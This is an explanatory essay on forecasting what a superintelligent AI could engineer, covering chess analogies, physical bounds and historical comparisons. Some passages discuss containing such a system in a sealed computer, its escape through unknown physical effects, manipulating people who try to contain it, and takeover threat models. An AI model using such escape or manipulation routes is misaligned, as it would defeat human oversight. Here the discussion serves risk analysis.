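# Forecasting the engineering capabilities of a superintelligent system

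## What is being forecast, and why it is disputed

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science and engineering, though definitions vary. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of the dangers of such systems, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he does not think there is one standard definition. He uses the word to mean something better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. He thinks that picturing an Einstein of everything still understates the gap between such a system and humans, which he compares to the gap between an average person and a mouse or an ant.

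Writers on the subject often predict that a superintelligent system would build molecular machinery, swarms of solar collectors around the Sun, and spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. Some critics reply that nobody can know what it would build, any more than a medieval villager could have foreseen refrigeration. Others think that physics and the slowness of laboratory work already narrow the possibilities a good deal.

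A superintelligent system is still hypothetical. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents, working unaided, succeed at nearly half of the AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and described people as still central to the work. That autumn METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the rival company Anthropic and found that researchers there use the company's models mainly as assistants, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weak points. These reports cover AI research, most of which happens on computers and is a long way from the superhuman design of physical machines.

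### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could exceed people, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It improves with more members or better organisation, and does especially well on tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and, in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

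A fast system designing a jet engine might finish a year of calculations in a morning, then wait months for parts to be cast and tested. A million copies of a competent engineer could simulate a million blade shapes at once. A system that reasons better might notice that a different kind of engine does the job with a tenth of the parts, which greater speed or more copies would not guarantee.

A forecaster can partly understand the effects of greater speed and numbers by imagining ordinary engineers with more time and more colleagues. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, take a similar approach in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they imagine a civilisation of copies of Steve Jobs, Marie Curie, John von Neumann and other gifted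 people, all running at 10,000 times human speed. They accept that this civilisation would have to wait for experimental results, but expect it to look for ways to shorten the wait. This method doesn't work for differences in the quality of thinking, on which the argument for unforeseeable products mostly rests.

Numbers and quality may not be as distinct as the definitions imply. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher and critic of Bostrom's book, wrote in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) that he found it difficult to separate humanity's collective intelligence from that of its members. In his account, people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another and plan together.

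### Four questions about one machine

An agent's engineering capability is the set of devices, materials and processes that it can design and get built within a given time and with given resources. A blueprint for a machine does not count until someone can produce the metal it requires, and the same system has a smaller capability with a month and a rented laboratory than with a decade and an industrial economy.

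The claim that a superintelligence "could build" some device therefore runs together four questions:

1. Do the laws of physics permit the device?
2. Could an engineer of the given ability design it?
3. How soon could that engineer get it built, and with what resources?
4. Would the system choose this device over others that serve its purpose?

The history of the aeroplane shows why it helps to ask separately whether a machine is physically possible, how to design it, when it will be built and what people will choose to do with it. Birds showed that flight was possible, and as Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their supplement, inventors spent centuries trying to build flying machines because of that evidence. Design was harder. Birds flap their wings, but the aeroplanes that worked had fixed wings and a separate propeller, and their inventors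 had to learn how to control them. The date also depended on having an engine light enough for its power. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, a year nobody could have predicted in 1700 by watching birds. People have since used the same knowledge to build crop dusters, bombers and airliners. Engineers were also able to design and build Concorde, yet airlines retired it in 2003 and kept flying slower aircraft.

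Sound reasoning about physics can precede the hardware by decades. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires. The first rocket to pass an altitude of 100 km flew 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky was even right that the fuel should be liquid rather than gunpowder, but his equation for the motion of a rocket could not be used to predict when such a rocket would fly. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will achieve something, and they treat how long a new technology would take as a separate question.

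What a system could build is also a separate question from what it would choose to build. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards an outcome. Two excellent predictors with the same information tend to agree, since there is only one reality to check them against, but two excellent steerers can pursue opposing outcomes, as equally skilled generals do when they fight on opposite sides. A forecaster with a complete list of what a system could build would therefore still need to know its goal to predict what it would build, and even then several designs might serve that goal about equally well.

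### Bounds

A forecaster who cannot name the exact machine may still be able to estimate how well that kind of machine could perform. These estimates often span very wide ranges, so people give them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An airliner at 900 km/h is a little over two orders of magnitude faster than a walker at 5 km/h, and six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

An upper bound is a performance that no designer can exceed, such as the speed of light for any signal. An existence proof is something already observed that shows a performance is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of algae, which show that solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide can copy themselves. Algae also provide a lower bound on capability, which is a performance that a better designer could match or exceed. They can double their numbers in less than a day,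 so a doubling time of one day is attainable.

A lower bound of this sort holds however large the intelligence gap (the difference in cognitive ability between the system and the people forecasting it), because a cleverer designer can still use what already works. But the bound may be far too low. It also doesn't indicate when a system could reach it, since algae already exist and nobody yet knows how to design one from scratch.

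An upper bound on capability is only as reliable as the physics behind it, and it is easy to read too broadly. *Strong uncontainability*, a page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, gives the example of turning lead into gold. Chemists know the rules of their subject so precisely that even an arbitrarily smart agent should fail to do this with non-radioactive chemical reagents. But nuclear reactions do turn some elements into others, so the bound rules out only one method, and a forecaster who took it to mean that nobody can make gold from lead would be wrong.

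### The case that the products are unforeseeable

The LessWrong page also contains the central argument of those who distrust such bounds. Suppose someone asked a person from the 10th century how a person from the 20th might cool a house. They would understand the question and might cleverly suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner and, more importantly, would not recognise one even from an exact blueprint. They would see no reason to expect cold air from it, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

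The page calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can use facts unknown to an observer in this way, so that the observer would not recognise that its plan could work, even if shown it. Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea, set the story in the 11th century in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He set it in 1517 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he offered "magic" as a metaphor for what the later society can do.

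The argument then generalises from this single case. Earlier generations could not have recognised solutions that later ones find ordinary, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe. People in the 10th and 20th centuries also had the same kind of brain, whereas a superintelligence would have greater ability as well as any advantage in knowledge. On this view, the historical gap, if anything, understates the coming one.

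The induction is weaker in some fields than in others. Even according to the LessWrong page, strong uncontainability cannot hold everywhere, since no opponent, however brilliant, can surprise a competent player at tic-tac-toe if the opponent can act only by making legal moves. The dispute is about where engineering lies between tic-tac-toe and a world whose laws are wholly unknown.

### The case for useful bounds

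Skeptics cite several obstacles, only some of which are physical limits. One is the difficulty of prediction. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as defenders of a possible fast leap in intelligence, whereas Anderson and Lawrence hold that the complexity of the world limits prediction and therefore intelligence. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in the initial measurements grow with time, looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, and past some horizon extra computing power helps little. Sotala accepts that the limit is real but doubts how much it constrains an AI system, because its existence does not imply that humans are anywhere near it. He concludes that AI systems could plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks.

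Missing data is another obstacle. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that most of what a system would need to learn to build nanomachines cannot be learned from unrelated experiments. If so, even a very able designer with good theories would have to spend time running laboratory experiments on nanomachines.

Epoch AI's essay disputes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, that a population of superhuman AI agents would likely have inventions such as "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two. The forecast makes sense if a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book, came close to saying this when he called human brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. Epoch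 AI doubts this. A nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, so the institute wants people to estimate the difficulty of each technology separately.

The obvious objection to such a forecast is that nobody can predict what a mind they don't understand will build, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI responds by modeling a weaker system, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If an analyst could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too, and the analyst would not need to know how the smarter ones think. This is a good reply, but it works in only one direction. An analyst who showed that the expert-level AIs would probably fail would learn little about the smarter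 ones. Epoch AI claims only that this result would help to identify which abilities the disagreement depends on.

Yudkowsky accepts that some things can be known. He and Soares write that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess many inventions of the next hundred years, but would not have been totally helpless, because people have used technical reasoning to predict some machines long before anyone could build them. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they say that the exact technology of a superintelligence is difficult to predict, but that its closeness to the physical limits is easier to predict. Epoch AI grants that there is some truth in the chess comparison.

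Separating the four questions resolves much of the dispute. The air conditioner example is mainly evidence about which design a more knowledgeable agent would choose, while a physical limit is evidence about how well any design could perform, so both sides can be right. They still disagree about whether present physics is complete enough to give reliable limits, and about how much waiting for experiments a better mind could avoid.

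### What depends on the answer

According to Sotala, preparing for a system that could gain enough capability to take control of the world before anyone could react requires a very different approach from preparing for decades of gradual progress. The choice between them depends most on when the capabilities would arrive, which a calculation of physical limits does not establish.

Containment also relies on a forecast, in this case an upper bound on what the system can do. The LessWrong page discusses whether people could safely run a superintelligence inside a sealed computer with few channels to the outside, and whether they could rule out its reaching the world through an unknown physical effect. Inspection relies instead on the need for experiments. If nanomachines require a long series of distinctive tests, people who watch laboratories and suppliers have something to look for.

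AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as arguing that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. In the book's supplement, they write that it does not actually matter how close such a system could get to the physical limits. By their argument, a fairly modest lower bound on its capabilities is enough to decide against building it. A reader who rejects the premise about control, or who wants to know how many years of warning to plan for, needs much more than a lower bound.

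## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge encountered the problem of predicting a stronger mind when he tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on LessWrong, quotes Vinge's recollection. Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails when a writer tries to imagine minds greater than his own.

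Yudkowsky uses chess to argue that one cannot fully predict an agent more capable than oneself. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. A spectator who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves at another board. So a spectator who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict everything it will do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. One commenter there objects that a patient person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by carrying out its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

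The argument only rules out predicting every move. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in 2017, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and that experts can follow most of its moves. A forecaster who is stronger than the player can more easily assign good probabilities to individual moves. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a model that gives a probability to each move a player might make, but it relies on strong chess programs to judge how good the moves are. People forecasting a superintelligence's engineering have no stronger engineer to consult in the same way.

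### Why the result is easier to predict than the moves

Chess players have ratings on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A gap of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An engine rated 3,300 should therefore take about 99 points from 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2,500.

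A person who doesn't know the rules of chess can still calculate an engine's expected score against a weaker player, such as 0.99, from the difference in their Elo ratings alone. The calculation doesn't help them predict the engine's first move. It also depends on ratings drawn from thousands of earlier games, and there is no such record for superintelligent engineers.

An onlooker can be unsure of every move a player will make and still be sure of the result. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn of the chess computer Deep Blue, the onlooker assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and the onlooker has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using those probabilities. On any given turn, the onlooker has the same expectations about both players' moves, but should expect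 Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that looks terrible probably is terrible if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, its search has probably found something the onlooker missed.

Vingean uncertainty is the state of being less sure of an agent's actions but more sure of their result. It requires a large gap in ability between the forecaster and the agent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won its first three games against the champion Lee Sedol and then lost the fourth, which surprised Yudkowsky. In a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, he used the name "Kasparov Window" for play that is partly superhuman but still has flaws a human can learn to exploit, and he acknowledged that the window may be wider than he had thought.

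### From the chessboard to the workshop

The result of a chess game is predictable partly because everyone knows what the players want. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn, but expects to end up at the airport. A passenger who doesn't know the destination can predict very little, and a forecaster who doesn't know a superintelligence's aims is in much the same position.

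The rules carry over better than the goal, though not completely. Physicists know the laws that govern most of the conditions engineers work in, but nobody can list every device those laws permit the way a chess program can list every legal move in a position. A more knowledgeable engineer may also use effects that the forecaster has never heard of, as in the air conditioner example.

Checkmate is the same for every chess player, but whether a machine works depends on its purpose. Once the purpose is fixed, the test can be just as clear. A fusion power plant either delivers more energy than it consumes or it doesn't. One way to make engineering forecasts more like chess forecasts is therefore to make them conditional, for example by asking whether a system would succeed if people asked it for a fusion plant and it tried to supply one.

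A forecaster can also look for things that are useful for almost any purpose. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a giant alien machine. They might not know what it was for, but they could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move energy, and infer that a capable designer had built it. Forecasting is harder because there is no machine to examine. The EA Forum post argues that a superintelligence that wants to affect the world will need to get energy from a source such as the Sun or the Earth and transport it, and that its heat engines must obey the usual limit on efficiency. These predictions are plausible, but they are too general to show which technologies it would build, since they fit a windmill as well as a fusion reactor.

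Extra ability doesn't help against a competent tic-tac-toe player, since even perfect play can only draw. Some physical tasks have similar limits. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks, and no intelligence could predict what happens next from any possible measurement.

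An engineer, however, is less restricted than a tic-tac-toe player. Someone who needs the ball to reach a particular hole can cut a groove in the table. Even the tic-tac-toe player may have unexpected options. Yudkowsky imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. One commenter on the EA Forum post suggests ordering tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by how many strategies they allow, and extrapolating. Ability would then matter more in the real world than it does in chess, although three board games are weak evidence for a trend.

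### Playing without a queen

The EA Forum post argues from chess that superintelligence cannot make up for every disadvantage, since even superhuman play cannot make up for a missing queen. It puts AlphaZero's strength at about 3,500 Elo and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, and estimates that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should then beat it easily, with an expected score of 0.997 by the Elo formula.

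The post offered no games to support this, but there are now many. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that an ordinary version of the engine, adjusted to take more risks, lost to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024 when it played without one of its knights (knight odds). Developers then trained a network for such games by having it play at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play, as *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains. By December the new network was beating Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's.

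The table shows these matches and some later ones. The later figures come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from two forum threads by Larry Kaufman, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Kaufman is the grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers. A time of 3+2 means the human has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. Leela always moves quickly.

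| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Leela's share of the points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | David Navara | mostly 3+2 | 30% of 10 games | Leela Chess Zero |
| a knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15+10 | 83% of 18 | Marcogio9 |
| a knight | Awonder Liang | mostly 3+2 | 68% of 14 | Leela Chess Zero |
| a knight | Joel Benjamin | 10+3 | 90% of 77 | Kaufman |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 68% of 14 | Kaufman |
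| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3+2 | 75% of 59 | Leela Chess Zero |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90+30 | 71% of 31 | Leela Chess Zero |
| a queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | 41% of 34 | Leela Chess Zero |
| a queen | Joel Benjamin | 10+3 | 6% | Kaufman |

The objection holds when Leela plays without its queen against grandmasters who have some time to think. Benjamin, rated about 2,485, scored 94%. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a gap of about 480 points, so Leela was playing at roughly 2,000, far below a grandmaster but well above the post's estimate of 1,500. The estimate is much further off in blitz, where by the end of 2025 a human needed to be close to the level of an International Master, a title that requires a rating of about 2,400, to break even.

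The chess engine Leela usually wins even when it starts without a knight or rook. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that players in the world's top 50 had at one point scored 4% in 80 knight-odds games, with no wins. Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, then scored 2 points out of 16. In the slow rook-odds games in Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% by the chess site Lichess's measure, and some people lost with 90–92%.

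Giving the human more time reduces Leela's advantage. The project estimates that Leela's rook-odds play is about 600 points weaker at 90+30 than at 3+2, and that a player rated around 2,400 would be an even match for it at the slower pace. The post's method would give a similar rating of 2,500, counting a rook as five pawns. Kaufman (2025) recounts in the same forum thread that Leela did poorly on the first day of a match with Benjamin at knight odds and 60+30, then won the remaining games by a margin of one.

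Many of the online games behind these scores were casual, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs a large number of them, suggests that they make Leela look somewhat better than it is. A commenter there who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter gave up some material to trade off the remaining pieces. This makes chess simpler, more like tic-tac-toe, and leaves Leela fewer ways to create problems for its opponent.

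The reason for Leela's improvement matters for engineering. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply well, so when it is a queen down, every move looks more hopeless the deeper it searches. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured win rates at queen odds against a fixed opponent. As the number of positions examined per move rose from 100 to 800 to 20,000, the win rate of an ordinary search rose from 23% to 35% and then fell to 25%. Joshi's alternative stops refining its estimate of the opponent's replies after a small number of visits, so the imagined opponent keeps making mistakes. The win rate with this method rose from 37% to 58% to 82%.

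The chess engine Leela can make up for starting without a rook by inducing its opponent to make mistakes that lose material. An engineer who lacks a furnace has no opponent whose mistakes could make up for it. These odds games are better evidence about contests with people, such as attempts to keep a system contained, than about building machines. They do show that a system's strength on equal terms is a poor guide to how large a disadvantage it can overcome.

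### From a weaker agent to a stronger one

If a billion expert-level AIs could achieve something, a much smarter system with the same time, laboratories and materials could achieve it too, because it could follow the same plan. Forecasters don't need to predict the plan it would actually use. According to Epoch AI, people often argue this way about the economy, asking how fast it would grow if AI merely matched human abilities.

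The inference holds only if the stronger system is at least as good as the experts at every task in the plan. Epoch AI mentions that a superintelligence's abilities may be uneven. One that was brilliant at theory but clumsy with laboratory samples might fail where the experts succeeded. More computing power, or a higher score on a related task, doesn't guarantee that a system can do everything a weaker one can. In Joshi's results, for example, the ordinary search played worse at queen odds with 20,000 positions per move than with 800.

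A proof that the expert-level AIs would fail doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail too, because the superintelligence may have plans that were unavailable to them. Joshi writes, for example, that before 2023 even the top chess engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2,000 at piece odds. Anyone who concluded then that the handicap was too large to overcome would have been wrong within about two years.

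The exceptions are failures that have nothing to do with ability, so a forecaster learns more from why the expert-level AIs failed than from the fact that they failed. If they fail because the machine would have to send signals faster than light, a smarter system will fail too. If they fail because they cannot find a suitable catalyst, a smarter system might find one. A test that takes two years is harder to classify, because a smarter system might not be able to shorten the test but might design a machine that doesn't need it.

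## Comparisons between earlier and later societies

The claim that a superintelligence's machines are unforeseeable rests largely on comparisons between people living a thousand years apart. Unlike two chess players, who know the same rules however unequal their skill, these people do not share the same knowledge of nature. The best-known comparison involves the air conditioner.

### Cooling a house in the 10th century

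A clever person in 10th-century Baghdad could suggest several ways to cool a house, such as thicker walls, a room below ground or wet cloth hung in a doorway. Wet cloth works because water absorbs heat as it evaporates. Builders were already using this effect as a matter of craft, and modern air conditioners rely on it too.

An air conditioner also evaporates a liquid inside the house, but it keeps the vapour in a closed loop and uses it again. With the common refrigerant R-134a, the cycle runs roughly like this:

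1. The liquid enters a coil of pipe indoors at about 3.5 times atmospheric pressure. It boils at 5 °C at that pressure, so the air in the room boils it and loses heat.
2. An electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes the vapour to about 12 times atmospheric pressure and heats it.
3. At the higher pressure the vapour condenses at about 46 °C. In a second coil outdoors it turns back into liquid and gives up its heat, even on a 35 °C day.
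4. The liquid passes through a narrow valve to the low-pressure side, cools and starts again.

The design works because a liquid's boiling point changes with pressure. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to expect heat to move from a cool room to a hot street. Evangelista Torricelli demonstrated air pressure only in the 1640s, Joseph Black measured the heat that boiling absorbs in the 1760s, and electric motors date from the 19th century. A 10th-century reader of the blueprint would therefore see only two coils of pipe, a sealed pot and some wire.

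An agent is strongly uncontainable only if it has both knowledge that the observer lacks and the means to carry out its plan. A modern engineer stranded in the 10th century without copper wire or a pressure-tight pipe would know why an air conditioner works but could not build one.

The definition covers only an observer who has neither seen the machine run nor heard it explained, so it is narrower than the story suggests. Anyone who felt the cold air from the vent would be convinced that the machine worked. A builder who had used wet cloth for cooling might understand the explanation in an afternoon, with a demonstration or two. A more extreme possibility is a machine that people could not understand even after seeing it work and hearing it explained, as a chimpanzee cannot understand an air conditioner, but the 10th-century case is not evidence for this.

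A baffling design also does not prove that its designer is more capable. Yudkowsky points out that a system might surprise people by searching a part of the possibilities that they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

The case for strong uncontainability is best in subjects that people only partly understand. Human psychology is the usual example, since it is complicated and earlier tricks for exploiting it often came as a surprise. The case is weaker in well-measured subjects such as ordinary chemistry. The absence of visitors from other civilisations is also weak evidence against it. If some undiscovered effect allowed travel faster than light, an older civilisation could have used it to get here, and it would be harder to explain why nobody has. This evidence bears only on discoveries with effects that people could see across a galaxy. A civilisation with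 much better catalysts, for example, might leave no trace that a telescope could find.

### Armies with unequal weapons

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss war in *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of their book. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their guess that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", as when the Aztecs faced guns. According to The Spectator Australia, the book's Aztecs wait confidently for the Spanish because they don't know that guns exist. The chapter also imagines someone teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. This case is closer to engineering because the blacksmith could follow the instructions correctly without knowing what the finished object would do.

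The conquest of Mexico is a poor test of what better technology can do alone. According to Kokotajlo (2020), Hernán Cortés began the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 allied native warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of the attacking force. Smallpox had already killed many people on all sides. The previous summer, the Spanish had fought their way out of the same city with heavy losses, including guns. Cortés's skill at finding allies mattered at least as much as his weapons. This is a reason to worry that a small, clever group could take power, but it is little evidence of what such a group could build.

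*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes another comparison from the book, in which a cavalry regiment from 1825 faces a modern military. This comparison is cleaner because technology alone would decide the battle. The cavalry officers knew muskets and artillery rockets, so they could have guessed that later guns would fire faster and later rockets would fly further. But they had no way to foresee that an operator might steer a rocket by radio, since nobody deliberately produced radio waves until the 1880s.

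Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power and that historical analogies can mislead, especially for a technology without a clear precedent. A more specific problem with these comparisons is that the Spanish arrived with cannons and the modern army arrives with the output of a whole industry, while a newly built superintelligence would first have to get its weapons made.

### Brains and accumulated knowledge

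These comparisons are all between people with essentially the same brains who differ in accumulated knowledge and the institutions and tools that go with it, so none of them measures the effect of a difference in intelligence.

One response is that a real gap in intelligence would matter more than the gap between earlier and later societies. Yudkowsky made this case in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He argued that people overlook the power of the brain because everyone they deal with has a similar one. They see the difference it makes only when they compare humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans build things that chimpanzees could not design. If such a modest change in the brain had such a large effect, another change of similar size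 might too.

Hanson replied that a factor of four was not nearly enough to show that better brains don't bring diminishing returns. Kraus likewise considers it far from certain that machine intelligence will jump the way human intelligence did, and we can't tell from one example how often such jumps happen.

The other response is that intelligence achieves little without accumulated knowledge. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and spent most of that time with stone tools, so a human brain evidently doesn't produce refrigerators by itself. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and prepared it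 in a way that made it safe to eat. The explorers also gathered and pounded nardoo but didn't copy the full preparation, and they kept getting weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Henrich also describes John Franklin's Arctic expedition. In 1848, 105 of its men abandoned two ice-bound ships near King William Island, and all of them died in a region where Inuit families lived. The men were as intelligent as the Inuit, but they lacked the local techniques that the Inuit had worked out over many generations, and they had only months to work out their own.

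Henrich also draws on experiments with apes and children. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) found that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone. In Henrich's view, humans became more capable than other apes mainly because they copy one another well enough for knowledge to build up. But adults are much better than toddlers at physical reasoning, so the experiment can't show that raw ability was unimportant.

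Neither response applies fully to a superintelligence. A system trained on much of what people have written starts with far more knowledge than Burke had, and many copies of it could work together to add more. But the preparation of nardoo wasn't in any book available to Burke, and much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running is likewise in the habits of its staff. The explorers' experience is therefore a better warning about trades with a lot of unwritten knowledge than about fields like aerodynamics, where an engineer can calculate a good deal from published equations.

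### Does the present resemble the 10th century?

The physicist Sean Carroll has argued since 2010 that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are completely known. If he is right, the present differs in an important way from the 10th century in the air conditioner story, which depends on people not knowing the relevant physical laws.

Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that the particles and forces in ordinary matter obey equations physicists already know, and that later discoveries won't change what those equations predict in everyday conditions. An unknown particle that noticeably affected ordinary matter would have to interact with something in atoms, such as electrons. Quantum field theory connects the chance that the particle bumps into an electron with the chance that an electron and its antiparticle produce it when they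 collide. Physicists have run such collisions for decades, so they should have seen the particle. Any particles still to be found must interact too weakly, be too heavy or decay too quickly to matter in everyday life. Similarly, sensitive balances would have detected any new force unless it is very weak or acts only over tiny distances.

The claim does not cover dark matter, the insides of black holes or the first moments of the universe. It also depends on quantum field theory being the right framework at these energies, as Carroll acknowledges.

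Carroll's claim is about the conditions that physicists have tested, so the history of gravity supports it more than it undermines it. Newton's theory still works where people had tested it, and engineers still use it to design bridges. Its replacement mattered at high speeds, in strong gravity or where clocks had to be extremely accurate. The standard objection to Carroll's claim is that physicists have been confident before. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* notes that Newton's theory also had extensive observations behind it until people found conditions where it failed, and adds that a superintelligence that found a similar discrepancy today might do things that now seem impossible.

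A better objection is that the 10th century lacked more than fundamental laws. A person could have a perfect list of particles and forces and still not know that pressure changes a liquid's boiling point. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists now completely knew the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry", and that the difficulty lay in solving the equations. He was broadly right, but materials continued to surprise people. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any superconductor then known. A physicist who saw the recipe before then would have had little reason to expect this. Physicists still don't agree on how such materials work, though few expect the answer to involve a new particle.

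### What a physicist of 1930 could have recognised

The year 1930 is a useful test because physicists had worked out most of quantum mechanics by then but did not yet have the technology it led to. The table lists what was still missing in 1930 for each of four later machines.

| Machine | First worked | Known in 1930 | Still missing | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | how electrons move through a crystal, in outline | how semiconductors and their surfaces behave; very pure germanium | new facts and designs |
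| Laser | 1960 | light can trigger an excited atom to emit more light (Einstein, 1917) | a way to keep enough atoms excited; mirrors to send the light back through them | mainly a new design |
| Fission reactor | 1942 | nuclei contain enormous energy | the neutron (1932); fission (1938); the nuclear forces | new facts and, in part, new laws |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | 1970s | some nuclei act as tiny magnets | measurements of their signals in ordinary matter; a way to turn signals into pictures; fast computers | new facts and designs |

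The verdict on the reactor is debatable. Physicists had no theory of the forces inside a nucleus in 1930, but the engineers who built the first reactor relied largely on measurements of how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite. Either way, a blueprint would have made little sense in 1930. It would have shown a large stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside, and physicists who didn't know about the neutron had no reason to expect the stack to produce power. This is very similar to the air conditioner case, but the gap is 12 years instead of a thousand.

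In January 1930 Julius Lilienfeld received a US patent on a device that used an electric field to control the current through a thin film. Most transistors today work on the same principle, but there is no good evidence that he got one to work. A physicist at the time could have understood what the device was supposed to do without knowing which material would make it work.

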